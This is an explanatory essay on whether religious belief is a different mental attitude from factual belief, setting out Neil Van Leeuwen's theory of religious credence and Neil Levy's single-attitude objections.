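# Is religious belief a different attitude from factual belief?

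## Belief, content and attitude

In the everyday sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. English uses the same verb when people believe that there is beer in the fridge, that Chicago is north of Houston and that God is watching them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether all three are the same kind of mental state. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that religious belief is usually a different state of mind from matter-of-fact belief. Understanding his proposal, and what his critics reject, requires distinguishing what a person believes from how the person believes it.

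### Content and attitude

Bob believes that coffee is acidic. Jennifer, who hasn't made up her mind, hypothesises that it is acidic. Greg hypothesises that it is alkaline, and Sam believes that it is alkaline. The example is Van Leeuwen's, and the four people fill a small grid:

| | Coffee is acidic | Coffee is alkaline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes | Bob | Sam |
| Hypothesises | Jennifer | Greg |

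Content is what a mental state represents, for example that coffee is acidic. Attitude is the way a mind holds and uses that content. Bob and Jennifer have different attitudes to the same content, while Bob and Sam have the same attitude to different contents. Every cell of the grid is filled, so content and attitude vary independently, and nobody can tell from the content alone which attitude a person takes to it. The difference in attitude affects what people do. Bob orders tea if acid upsets his stomach, while Jennifer looks for litmus paper.

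Coffee is acidic, so the content of Sam's belief does not match the world, but Sam believes no less than Bob does. For the same reason, the claim that religious people take a special attitude to their doctrines does not imply anything about whether the doctrines are true.

Believing, supposing, imagining and hypothesising are all cognitive attitudes, meaning they concern how things are or might be. Desires and hopes, which philosophers call conative, concern how a person would like things to be. A person can have a content in mind, even vividly, without believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line looks longer than another even to a person who believes they are equal. People also sometimes remember events that they believe never happened. In *The Puzzle of Belief*, Van Leeuwen and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2023) use both cases to argue that believing is something more than what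 perception or memory provides.

Two beliefs can have the same content and involve the same attitude but differ in their internal representation. For example, a person who grew up counting in base sixteen can think that twice ten is twenty, as anyone else can, but presumably represents it differently. So when two beliefs behave differently, the attitudes may differ, the contents may differ, or the mind may find one representation easier to work with than the other.

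### Explaining action by belief and desire

If content doesn't reveal the attitude, something else has to. The usual place to look is action.

The classic account of acting for a reason comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a want, an urge or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called this pair of attitude and belief the "primary reason" for the action, and argued that it causes the action.

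That last step was controversial in 1963. Many philosophers then thought that a reason makes sense of an action by fitting it into a larger pattern, without causing it. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In one of his examples, James goes to church to please his mother. Suppose James also believes that God wants him there. That would be a good reason for going, but it may not be why he went. To say which reason he acted on, we need the word "because", and Davidson thought the word gets its meaning from causation.

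From this, later philosophers came to describe a belief as a state that, together with a desire, causes actions that would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is beer in the fridge walks to the fridge. She gets her beer if the belief is true, but the belief explains her trip equally well if a flatmate drank the last one.

This is hard to fault as a description of what beliefs do, but it is less clear whether it also distinguishes beliefs from everything else in the mind. Davidson wasn't trying to make that distinction in 1963. He listed knowing, perceiving, noticing and remembering alongside believing, and any of them would serve his purpose.

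### Acting on what one imagines

A small boy, Benny, misses his mother. He wants to hug her, imagines that his teddy bear is her, and hugs the bear. If what he imagines were true, the hug would satisfy his desire. So his imagining meets the compact description of belief, yet he doesn't believe that the bear is his mother.

The philosopher J. David Velleman raised this difficulty in his essay "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), though the teddy bear is Van Leeuwen's illustration. Velleman's central case is a child who pretends to be an elephant, which *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, describes along with several others. The child imagines that her arm is a trunk and that the chair beside her is a pail of water, wishes for a drink, and swings her arm towards the chair. In another case, a man hangs at a great height in a metal cage that he knows to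 be secure, imagines falling, and clings to the bars. Hume had used the man in the cage to show that imagination can stir up fear, and Velleman added the clinging. Velleman concluded from such cases that imagining can play the same part in producing action as believing does, so a state's role in action cannot be what makes it a belief.

Velleman disagreed with the view that a child pretending to be an elephant just has ordinary beliefs about how elephants behave and an ordinary desire to behave like one. He thought this view makes the child a detached impersonator who never enters the game, and that it doesn't explain how children invent new ways of pretending. He also thought it fits poorly with how children develop, since they are better than adults at pretending but worse at telling fact from fiction.

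Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich nevertheless defended a version of the idea in 2003. On their account, the pretender forms a conditional belief, "if such-and-such were the case, then this would happen", and wants to behave roughly as one would in that case. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief* (2009), objected with an example in which he pretends to be a student with a bad grade and to shoot the professor, using a pen as a gun. He has never believed that he would shoot anyone over a grade. A defender could perhaps reply that the belief is about the student in the game, not the person playing him, so the example is not decisive. Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, has since argued along similar lines to Nichols and Stich that belief and desire can explain pretence without a separate attitude of imagining.

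Lucy O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, granted that a child pretending to be an elephant acts on her imaginings but denied that they work in the way beliefs do. Imagining a trunk and a pail is not enough to make the child move her arm. She also has to believe that she has an arm and that there is a chair in front of her within reach, and she has to let the arm stand for the trunk and the chair for the pail. Believing that she was an elephant would also have different effects from imagining it. If O'Brien really believed that she was an elephant, she writes, she would be looking for ways to resign from her job and break it to her family.

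According to Velleman, adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table don't run away because they also believe there is no bear, and that belief counteracts the imagining. A fair objection in the seminar handout is that if imagining and believing have the same power to move us, it's not obvious why the belief should determine what we do.

Velleman himself proposed that belief differs from imagining in its aim. Some mechanism or intention regulates a belief to keep it true, but nothing does this for a daydream. The proposal is appealing, but the handout records a difficult case for it too. A history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil's imagining is then regulated to keep it true, but it still isn't a belief.

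Van Leeuwen thought that Velleman had found a real gap in the compact description of belief but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. On his view, a fuller account of how beliefs guide action can still distinguish them from imaginings. He recalls playing in a muddy field as a boy, fighting imaginary monsters with a stick. His friend Chris shouted that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris, and Van Leeuwen stopped imagining monsters and went to pull his boot out. His imaginings had guided how he used the stick, but only while he believed that he was playing a game. His belief about the mud had influenced him throughout, since it was why he had suggested magic instead of walking over. Beliefs determine when a person acts on an imagining, but imaginings don't determine when a person acts on a belief.

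*Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026), a conference paper, argues that every recent attempt to show that imagining moves people to act is still open to a reply like O'Brien's, on which intermediate beliefs motivate the action. But even on O'Brien's account, behaving as if something were true is not enough to show that a person believes it. A woman who kneels to pray behaves as if God were listening. Her kneeling alone can't show whether she believes that God is listening in the same way that she believes there is beer in the fridge, or holds the idea in some other way. This uncertainty is no reason to think that she is pretending.

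### Where the question came from

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what separates believing something from merely conceiving it as a fiction. He suggested in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that the difference lies in a feeling we can't command at will. It can't be an extra idea attached to the things we believe, he argued, because the mind can join its ideas as it likes. We could then attach that idea to any fiction and believe whatever we pleased, and we find that we can't. In present-day terms, Hume saw that the difference between belief and fiction isn't a difference in content.

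Anthropologists came to the subject by another road. They often write sentences of the form "The So-and-so believe that…", and few of them, complained the French anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), have stopped to say what they mean by "believe". He named Rodney Needham, who wrote on the subject in 1972, as the most notable exception. Sperber had been pressing the point since his 1982 paper "Apparently Irrational Beliefs", which became a chapter of *On Anthropological Knowledge* (1985). There he separated factual beliefs, which people treat as plain knowledge, from representational beliefs, which they hold because they trust a source or an argument. (Van Leeuwen's "factual belief" is a term of his own with a different definition.)

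A third strand came from the study of planning and practical reasoning. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argued that people act on things they merely accept for a particular purpose, as well as on their beliefs. A builder drawing up next year's budget may suspect that he will get some good deals on materials, and say so over a drink, yet take it as given in the budget that he will get none, because overspending would hurt him more than overestimating. Someone planning a day of errands may take it for granted that the bookshop has the book she wants, without any real opinion about it, because this keeps the plan simple. Bratman called this acceptance in a context. A person's beliefs form the standing background to all of their deliberation, while an acceptance adjusts that background only in one context. He also distinguished acceptance from mere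 supposition and from pretence, since the builder is serious about his budget.

L. Jonathan Cohen made a related distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. For him, belief is passive and comes in degrees, from an inkling up to certainty, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. William Alston used Cohen's distinction to explain the cognitive side of religious faith, so the idea that a religious person might hold a doctrine without belief was in print well before 2014. In *Acceptance without Belief*, Jesús Mosterín (2002) wrote that we often use the single word "belief" for two cognitive attitudes, one involuntary and the same in every context, the other voluntary and tied to a context.

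### One kind of state or two

The word "belief" may, like "jade", cover more than one kind of thing. This is the favourite comparison in the debate, used by Sperber in 1997 and again by Van Leeuwen in 2014. People long took jade to be one kind of stone, until chemical analysis showed that the name covers two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. The stones look alike and the word is useful, but a chemist who still treated jade as one substance would get confused.

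Perhaps it isn't. The comparison shows that one word can refer to two things without anyone noticing, but people had to study the stones themselves to learn that this word did. For belief, the corresponding work is to find out whether the states people call beliefs differ in how they guide action, support inference and respond to evidence, and whether those differences occur together.

Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo take the long failure to define belief as a hint that religious and factual belief are different attitudes. For any proposed defining property, someone can find an apparent belief that lacks it. For example, many philosophers say that belief is involuntary, since nobody can simply decide to believe that it is Tuesday, but ethnographers describe people who seem to choose their religious beliefs. The failure might mean that there are several kinds of belief, but it might equally mean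 that belief is one kind with unclear boundaries, like many psychological kinds. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo care less about which states are called "belief" than about which properties occur together and what those groupings explain.

Van Leeuwen calls the religious attitude "religious credence", a term that is likely to mislead. In decision theory, a credence is a degree of confidence expressible as a probability, such as 0.7 that it will rain. Benjamin Lennertz, for instance, uses the word this way when he discusses how to act on imprecise credences. Religious credence is a reverent attitude that forms part of a person's identity, rather than a number, and it can be strong even when confidence is not. According to Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, many religious beliefs are central to people's identities without being high in subjective probability.

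There are two main answers to the question. On the two-attitude view, much religious belief is religious credence, a different attitude from factual belief, which is the matter-of-fact way people believe that dogs have noses. On the one-attitude view, people believe that God is watching in the same sense that they believe there is beer in the fridge. On this view, religious and factual beliefs differ because of what they are about or how easily the mind retrieves and uses them.

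## Van Leeuwen's case for two attitudes

In an interview published by the radio station KNKX (2014), Van Leeuwen traced his theory of religious belief to his Stanford dissertation, in which he had to address Hume's question about belief and fiction. He worked out an answer, then realised that it could also cover religious belief if he placed religious "beliefs" closer to fictions.

Suppose a woman who missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 believes that Thatcher is alive, and a devout Christian believes that Jesus Christ is alive. According to Van Leeuwen, the woman has a factual belief and the Christian has a religious credence. To make the distinction precise, he defined three properties that factual beliefs have and imaginings lack, and three more that are typical of religious credence.

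### Guiding action in every setting

An attitude is practical setting independent if it guides behaviour in every setting where its content is relevant to what the person is doing. A class of attitudes is practical setting independent if people use it to guide action in all settings. Factual beliefs meet both conditions.

The word "relevant" matters here because factual beliefs don't affect behavior when they have no bearing on the situation. Van Leeuwen believes that Napoleon was French and led armies, which doesn't usually affect how he orders a pizza. But he would use those beliefs if the pizza shop offered a discount for knowing Napoleon trivia, or if he were playing a game of make-believe about Napoleon. If he imagines that he is Napoleon, that guides his actions only during play. He wouldn't answer the shop's trivia questions by saying he was Napoleon, even though what he imagines is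 relevant to them.

In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, Van Leeuwen adds the case of Bridget, an actress at Starbucks who is silently rehearsing her lines as Lady Macbeth for that evening's performance. When the barista calls "Bridget", she goes to the counter. Assumptions for the sake of argument have a similarly limited influence on behavior. Someone who assumes in a debate that coffee causes cancer talks as if it did, but may well order a coffee afterwards.

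In the muddy field, Van Leeuwen's beliefs guided him even while he was playing. An experiment by the psychologists Golomb and Kuersten (1996) suggests that this is true of children generally. Adults pretended to have a picnic with children, using pieces of Playdough as biscuits, and then actually bit into one. The children were surprised, even disconcerted. If they had lost track of what the adult was holding, they would not have found it odd to see someone bite a biscuit. Van Leeuwen concludes that the children remained aware throughout the game that the biscuits were Playdough. Their beliefs about the Playdough let them use it as a biscuit and notice when the adult had stopped pretending.

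This is good evidence that beliefs about a prop stay active during play. Even if the children were startled only because the adult had broken the rules, they had to know a real bite from a pretend one. The experiment doesn't test the stronger claim that each factual belief guides behaviour whenever it is relevant. Van Leeuwen sets aside lapses such as forgetting as errors of performance. That seems reasonable, but it means that a single failure to act on a belief can't show that it isn't a factual belief. A pattern of failures that varied with the setting would be stronger evidence.

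### Supplying the background

Most people who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat into the sea go on to imagine it sinking, although falling into water doesn't logically imply sinking. They fill the gap with their beliefs that the statue is marble and that marble sinks.

The process doesn't work in reverse. A person who believes that the statue is marble and that marble sinks may imagine the statue falling into the sea, but she won't come to believe that it is sinking. Van Leeuwen notes that if she did, she would probably call the Italian coast guard.

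He calls this one-way relation cognitive governance. One class of attitudes governs another if it supplies the background information that people use to get from one attitude in the governed class to the next. Factual beliefs govern imaginings, but not the reverse. Every class trivially governs itself, but factual belief is unusual in governing the others generally. However, people leave out beliefs that contradict what they are imagining, as Nichols and Stich pointed out. Someone who imagines the statue in the sea has to ignore her belief that it stands in Florence.

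Harris and Kavanaugh (1993) used a stuffed teddy to pour imaginary milk, and then asked children to dry the wet part of the floor. Nobody had pointed to a spot, yet the children reliably sponged the patch directly below where the teddy had poured. They must have used what they knew about how liquids fall to work out where the imaginary milk would land.

Van Leeuwen's own classification complicates the use of this experiment. He separates factual beliefs from what he calls intuitive beliefs, which include people's untutored expectations about how objects move. Intuitive beliefs govern imagining, but education and evidence do little to change them, so he treats them as closely related to factual beliefs but distinct from them. The children's expectation that milk falls straight down could be an intuitive belief.

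Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) largely avoid the problem. They asked people what would be true in a story beyond what the text stated. Readers generally carried over facts of mathematics and science, social conventions and contingent facts, though which ones depended partly on how closely the story resembled reality. Folk physics can't account for all of that. In a study by Weisberg and colleagues (2013), children who chose pictures to continue a story strongly preferred realistic ones, even when the story was already fantastical, while adults tended to continue fantasy with more fantasy. So adults also use what they know about kinds of story, which Van Leeuwen accepts as a complication.

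Van Leeuwen gives another argument that beliefs govern imaginings but not the reverse. If imaginings supplied the background for beliefs as readily as beliefs do for imaginings, the contents of the two would merge, and people would lose track of what is real whenever they read a novel. Tamar Gendler has described cases in which imaginings do affect beliefs. Van Leeuwen replies that there can be a boundary between the two even if some imaginings cross it.

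The same pattern seems to hold for hypotheses. A chemist who hypothesises that a reaction produces acetylene, and believes that acetylene is flammable, will go on to hypothesise that the reaction produces something flammable, and she can test that. If she believes that the reaction produces acetylene but only hypothesises that acetylene is flammable, she won't believe that the product is flammable until she has confirmed it, say by seeing a flame. Van Leeuwen knew of no experiments on this in 2014 and relied on reflection alone.

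### Giving way to evidence

A man believes that his bike is in the garage and that Bryan isn't using it. He looks in the garage and finds no bike. He immediately stops believing the bike is there, without deciding to. He may also stop believing that Bryan isn't using it, even though he hasn't seen Bryan riding it, because that belief no longer fits with his other beliefs.

Van Leeuwen's definition of evidential vulnerability covers both beliefs. An attitude is evidentially vulnerable if it meets either of these conditions:

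- It tends to disappear, whether or not the person wants it to, when it conflicts with perception or when the person realises that it leads to a contradiction.
- It tends to disappear, whether or not the person wants it to, when it contradicts or fails to cohere with other attitudes that are evidentially vulnerable.

No other attitudes count as evidentially vulnerable. This recursive definition uses the term it defines, but it isn't circular, because every chain of vulnerable attitudes has to start from something that perception or contradiction can overturn. The man's belief about Bryan counts because it depends on his belief about the garage, which he can check by looking. A novelist's ideas about her characters may also have to fit together, but fitting with other inventions is not enough to make them evidentially vulnerable.

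The clause about contradiction covers mathematical beliefs, since nobody can check by looking whether there is a largest prime number. The condition that the person has no choice excludes attitudes that people revise in response to evidence but could have kept. For example, a chemist whose test result counts against her hypothesis can drop it or keep working with it.

There are general reasons to expect people to have states like this. Someone who believes that there are no hyenas nearby needs to stop believing it when she sees fresh hyena tracks. Van Leeuwen also draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske for the idea that a belief must respond to perceptual information from an object to be about that object.

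For experimental support, he turns to Kim, Kalish and Harris (2012), who studied children aged three and five. The children first heard two characters, Lion and Rhino, name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Later, one of the characters gave the same name to two unfamiliar objects that looked different, and another name to an object that looked like one of them. When drawing conclusions about these objects, the children relied on the names more if the speaker had been right earlier, and went by appearances if the speaker had been wrong.

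Van Leeuwen sees both parts of his definition in this result. The children rejected names that conflicted with what they could see, then used what they had learned about the speaker to decide what to believe about objects they didn't know. The evidence for this second step is convincing, but the rejected names are weaker evidence that beliefs disappear. A child who hears someone misname a pencil has probably never believed the wrong name, so the empty garage is a better example.

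Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn (2015) doubt that beliefs are so responsive to evidence. They argued from psychological experiments that people often acquire beliefs "in the same way we catch colds: through mere contact". Van Leeuwen replies that such arguments leave out the beliefs that people revise so routinely that they hardly notice. For example, a banker who gets an email moving a meeting to another room just goes to the new room. The definition also requires beliefs to give way when contrary evidence turns up, which they can do even if people acquired them uncritically.

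### The marks of religious credence

Van Leeuwen cites experiments and fieldwork to argue that many religious attitudes lack all three properties of factual belief. But imagining and hypothesising lack them too, so their absence doesn't show what kind of attitude religious credence is. He therefore gives it three properties of its own.

An attitude has perceived normative orientation if the person who holds it thinks that actions are virtuous because the attitude guides them. Taking an umbrella because you believe it is raining is sensible, but nobody thinks the belief makes it virtuous. A person who kneels because she holds that God is present may think that kneeling is good because this attitude guides it. Van Leeuwen borrows from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that religious people feel drawn towards a fuller kind of life and away from something awful. Their actions don't actually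 have to be moral, and their religion doesn't need an explicit moral code, but their sense that the actions are right has to go beyond etiquette or the rules of a game.

Religious credences can guide action in several ways. Late medieval Christians imitated a story when they tried to relive the life and suffering of Christ. People who hold that their ancestors want choice meat may slaughter an animal for them, though they typically eat the meat themselves. A Catholic who professes that bread becomes the body of Christ shows which community he belongs to. Sometimes a credence works with a desire just as an ordinary belief would, as when someone prays because he wants forgiveness and holds that prayer brings it.

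The next property is free elaboration. In his sermon "Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God" (1741), the colonial preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was much angrier with many living people, doubtless including some of his listeners, than with many already in hell. According to Van Leeuwen, this is consistent with the Bible, but nothing in the Bible entails it. Edwards or someone he borrowed from made it up, and Edwards preached it with complete seriousness.

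A class of attitudes is open to free elaboration if people imaginatively add to it in ways that no rational inference supports. People don't add to their factual beliefs this way. A person who believes there are raw almonds in her cupboard doesn't go on to believe there are cashews as well, even though nothing rules it out. By contrast, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes local Hindus who invent deities that the official texts don't mention, and ritual specialists among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands who improvise new details about their ancestors. Free elaboration still has limits, since people have to be able to remember the new ideas, which usually fit reasonably well with the old ones.

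The examples are less clear than they look. The Bible doesn't entail Edwards's claim, but that doesn't show he made it up, because an idea can have rational support without being entailed by anything. He said the sinners in his congregation might be "at ease and quiet", and he may have reasoned that complacent sinners provoke God more. Similarly, people who worship a deity that outsiders call invented may think she revealed herself to them. To tell elaboration from inference, a researcher would need to know how the person arrived at the idea, and sermons seldom record that.

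Finally, religious credences are vulnerable to special authority. A special authority is someone, such as a priest or shaman, whom the community reveres for his or her character and has in some way anointed. An expert's authority comes instead from knowledge of a subject, such as plants or the streets of Cleveland. Religious credences tend to disappear when a person realises that they contradict what a special authority has laid down, and they disappear because that authority laid it down. New credences also tend to form from what such authorities teach.

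Van Leeuwen compares a pastor with an expert computer consultant. A church can dismiss its pastor for an extramarital affair, but a company is unlikely to dismiss its consultant for one. The affair damages the pastor's authority but not the consultant's expertise, which shows that people hold pastors and consultants to different standards. He relies on a study of people leaving cults for the separate question of whether a congregation loses its beliefs when it loses its pastor. He grants that prestige influences factual beliefs too, but argues that people earn the relevant prestige differently in the two cases.

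### Two maps

Philosophers often describe beliefs as the map by which we steer. Van Leeuwen thinks we steer by more than one map at a time. In one of his examples, someone who pretends that a couch is a spaceship walks around it as a couch while pretending to fly it. She uses the couch map throughout but stops using the spaceship map when the game ends. An actress on stage likewise keeps track of where the trapdoor is while playing her part.

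Religious credences form a second map of this kind. A devout Catholic taking communion treats the wafer as the body of Christ while remaining aware of its texture. The factual map comes chiefly from perception and reasoning, and helps people avoid ditches and poisonous berries. The religious map comes from authorities and free elaboration, and it represents supernatural beings and marks things as sacred or sinful. Van Leeuwen pictures it as a coloured transparency laid over the factual map, giving religious colours to the people, places and events underneath. The two are therefore easy to mistake for a single map.

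The two maps can conflict. According to the review of *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person could on this view factually believe that the Earth is billions of years old while holding a religious credence that it is less than a million years old. This would be like believing one thing and imagining another. Having two maps means that factual belief and some other attitude, whether imagining or religious credence, can guide the same action together, not that people have only two cognitive attitudes.

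### Why the marks should go together

Van Leeuwen argues that the properties support each other. If they were unrelated, there would be little reason to treat them as the marks of two attitudes. A ditch is still there when a child starts playing pirates, so a belief that responds to evidence about ditches is worth keeping active in every setting. Such a belief also represents things that are really in the world, which makes it a good starting point for imagining what they might do.

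The properties of religious credence are also linked to one another. Free elaboration lets people extend their sense of what is right to situations their existing credences don't cover. People need material to elaborate on, which special authorities supply. These authorities also often set a community's norms.

Even so, Van Leeuwen allows for attitudes between factual belief and religious credence. He calls the two "attractor positions", meaning that attitudes tend to cluster around them within a larger space of possibilities. Intuitive beliefs, for example, are close to factual beliefs but resist evidence. He also describes an extremist credence, which ignores evidence but guides action in every setting. A single mixed attitude is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. But the clustering is an empirical claim, and if mixed attitudes were as common as the typical ones, the case for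 two attitudes would be much weaker.

Content and attitude vary independently here too. A history student in Cleveland who misread his textbook and a committed Maoist might both say that Mao's policies did not cause famine. The student may hold a factual belief, which he would presumably lose on rereading the page, while the Maoist may have a religious credence with the same content. Calling something a fact doesn't show that the attitude is factual belief, either. Van Leeuwen points out that someone who says, "I believe it's a fact that Jesus was born of a virgin" may well have a religious credence about what is a fact, just as a person can imagine that something is a fact.

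Van Leeuwen's theory also differs from the view of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that science and religion can't contradict each other because they deal with different subjects. Van Leeuwen thinks that most religions do make claims about the world. He argues that people often hold those claims differently from factual beliefs, even when the claims conflict with science.

If neither content nor wording determines whether a belief is a factual belief or a credence, a theorist could label any inconvenient belief a credence. Van Leeuwen accepts that anyone who says a belief is not a factual belief bears the burden of proof. They must provide evidence of which properties it lacks and an empirically motivated account of the properties it has instead.

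### Make-believe and group identity

Van Leeuwen developed the theory in his 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*. He argues that factual belief and religious credence both exist and are distinct attitudes, and that religious credence differs from factual belief in many of the same ways that the imagining behind pretend play does. Bill Littlefield's *Book Review* describes the book's opening scene, in which children in a schoolyard play with plastic figures and give them personalities and powers, such as calling down lightning. On Van Leeuwen's account, religious credence resembles imagining in how the mind handles it, but people also build identities around religious credence and treat some of the things it concerns as sacred. The comparison doesn't imply that worshippers think they are playing a game.

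The book adds involuntariness as a fourth mark of factual belief. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone who sees beer in the fridge can't help believing it is there, whereas people in some sense choose their religious credences. The 2014 definition of evidential vulnerability already required that people lose factual beliefs involuntarily, but the new mark also applies to gaining and keeping them. Van Leeuwen once asked a recent convert to Christianity why he had adopted his beliefs, and the man replied, "I wanted that as part of my life." The answer fits the theory but isn't decisive, since a person can want to believe something and still need persuading.

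Much of the book concerns why people would have an attitude that doesn't give way to evidence. Van Leeuwen's answer is that religious credences mark out members of a group. If you believe that the supermarket is open until nine and learn that it isn't, you change your mind almost without noticing. Someone whose commitments to a group changed that easily would be a poor member. The content of the credences matters too, because if the evidence compelled everyone to believe that God is a trinity, professing it wouldn't distinguish members from anyone else.

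In *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, Van Leeuwen explains the point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats and torture no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Being irrational gets the man something he couldn't have got by staying rational. Van Leeuwen thinks belonging to a group can work the same way. Someone who cooperates only because the evidence suggests he will benefit may leave when the evidence changes, and the other members know it. A person who holds to strange doctrines and makes major sacrifices for them shows that he won't leave so easily. He may also make himself unwelcome in other groups, which gives him less reason to leave.

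This explains why an attitude that resists evidence might be useful, but it doesn't show that people have one. A group could also recognise its members by doctrines that they factually believe because people they trust taught them, or by professions of belief that some members don't mean. Van Leeuwen can reply that a group wants its members to be loyal as well as to look loyal. But only studying believers can settle whether a separate attitude makes them loyal.

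Van Leeuwen extends the argument about groups beyond belief in gods. "Anything can be sacralized," he writes, and he suggests that political disputes over climate change are so polarised partly because people have turned what should be factual beliefs into markers of identity. He describes his thesis as "an existence claim, not a universal claim", meaning that some religious beliefs are credences, but not necessarily all. He expects religious credence to be widespread, but thinks researchers have to find out, for each community, which attitudes its members take to their doctrines.

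## The case for a single kind of belief

Van Leeuwen's critics mostly agree with him that religious people often fail to act on what they profess, but they deny that explaining this requires a second attitude. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, the philosopher Evan Westra calls such critics lumpers and theorists like Van Leeuwen splitters. As Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann describe it in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), the lumpers' view is that religious people simply think that gods exist, just as anyone thinks that tables exist. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended a view of this kind in several papers, appealing first to how easily the mind handles an idea and later to how much the idea contains.

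### Beliefs that are hard to use

Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, argued that when religious beliefs fail to guide people, it is for the same sort of reason that people fail to apply physics they have learned. Adults who studied mechanics at college still tend to predict motion by folk physics, the untaught picture they had before the course. They still believe what they were taught, but they find it hard to apply while a ball is in the air.

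His explanation starts from processing fluency, the ease with which the mind retrieves, understands and thinks with an idea. Fluency affects how intuitive an idea is, meaning whether it seems true to the person at that moment. People tend to act on intuitive ideas and draw inferences from them, but tend not to do so with unintuitive ideas, even ones they believe. Surroundings affect fluency because they contain cues that bring some ideas to mind and not others. A belief can therefore guide a woman in church but not at the office, even though her attitude stays the same.

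If this is right, beliefs unrelated to religion should come and go too, and Levy collected cases in which they seem to. In the best-known experiment on cognitive dissonance, people finished a boring task and then, for a small payment, told someone else that it was enjoyable. Afterwards they rated the task as more enjoyable than people who had told the same lie for a large payment did. Someone may think it unlikely that she will buy "a ferret or a gibbon or some other kind of pet", although the phrase also covers cats and dogs. People prefer a bet that a die will land on an even number to a bet that it will land on 1, 4 or 6, although each bet wins on three faces.

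Some religious ideas, though, are easy to use almost everywhere. In a reply to Van Leeuwen on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Levy pointed out that people have to suppress creationist ideas about species to reason with scientific ones, and that even scientists show signs of doing so. He doubts that "religion" names a single domain. How fluent an idea is depends partly on how easy it is to imagine and how closely it connects with a person's other beliefs and self-image, and religious ideas differ in all of these ways.

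Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* (2017), answered that Levy was wrong to compare religious people to physicists. A physicist catching a ball doesn't use d = ½gt², the formula for how far an object falls in t seconds, because the calculation is too slow. But nobody has to calculate anything to understand that God is watching. Van Leeuwen instead compares religious people to children on a playground. A child who is pretending that red blocks are biscuits will hand you a block when you ask for a biscuit. She stops doing this when the game ends, even though the idea is still just as easy to think about.

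He cited several lines of research to show that popular religious ideas are intuitive, one of which has since weakened. An early study suggested that prompting people to think analytically made them less religious, but *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that a larger replication failed, and that a link between religiosity and intuitive thinking appeared in only three of 13 countries. The better evidence comes from research on how people represent gods. People generally think of a god as a person with a few unusual powers, so they can apply what they already assume about persons. "God is watching" is therefore unlikely to be hard to process in the way mechanics is.

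Van Leeuwen also objected that ideas that are hard to process tend to make people think analytically, whereas reminders of religion make them think religiously. This objection is less convincing, because on Levy's theory a reminder makes the idea easier to process. A stronger objection is that none of the fluency research Levy cited was about religious ideas. He had shown that fluency could make a belief come and go, but not that the fluency of religious ideas changes quickly enough to explain why people act differently in different settings.

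### Is the thesis true by definition?

Van Leeuwen also replied that Levy's examples aren't factual beliefs. "Factual belief" is his own technical term, and he thinks Levy used it loosely. Someone who thinks a task was dull is partly evaluating it. Someone who thinks they won't buy a pet is forecasting their own behaviour from their preferences, and choosing a bet expresses a preference. He suggested that better examples would be the beliefs that one completed a task, that ferrets are animals and that a die has six sides.

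Van Leeuwen defines factual beliefs partly as states that guide action wherever they are relevant. A belief that doesn't do this isn't a factual belief in his sense, so it can't be a counterexample to the definition. That is harmless by itself, just as a mineralogist who defines jadeite by its composition needn't worry about green stones made of something else. The thesis about religion could still be false, because religious attitudes might turn out to have all the properties of factual belief. So the theory can be refuted, even though the definition seems to prevent it.

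Levy's cases are a stronger objection to the claim that the distinction is important. If the definition of factual belief also excludes evaluations, forecasts and much of physics, factual beliefs may be little more than what people find too obvious to notice, and religious doctrines are one of many kinds of thing it excludes. Van Leeuwen accepts part of this. He had already written in 2014 that political, theoretical and metaphysical beliefs might not be factual beliefs either, and that he began with religion because he had to begin somewhere. But the more kinds of mental state the definition excludes, the less we learn about a religious belief from knowing that it is excluded. The case for religious credence then depends on the properties that are supposed to be unique to it.

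The way he excludes Levy's examples is also somewhat awkward, because he relies largely on their contents, and on his own theory content is only a rough guide to attitude. A person could presumably hold that a task was dull as matter-of-factly as she holds that it took an hour.

Van Leeuwen's *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics* (2016) has a similar problem. It says that, by his definition, nobody can factually believe what she doesn't understand. A critic who explains a churchgoer's inaction by her poor grasp of a doctrine has therefore conceded that she doesn't factually believe it. But someone who takes a physicist's word for an equation she can't follow doesn't factually believe it either, and she doesn't revere it or build her identity around it. Her poor understanding isn't evidence of religious credence, so the churchgoer's isn't either.

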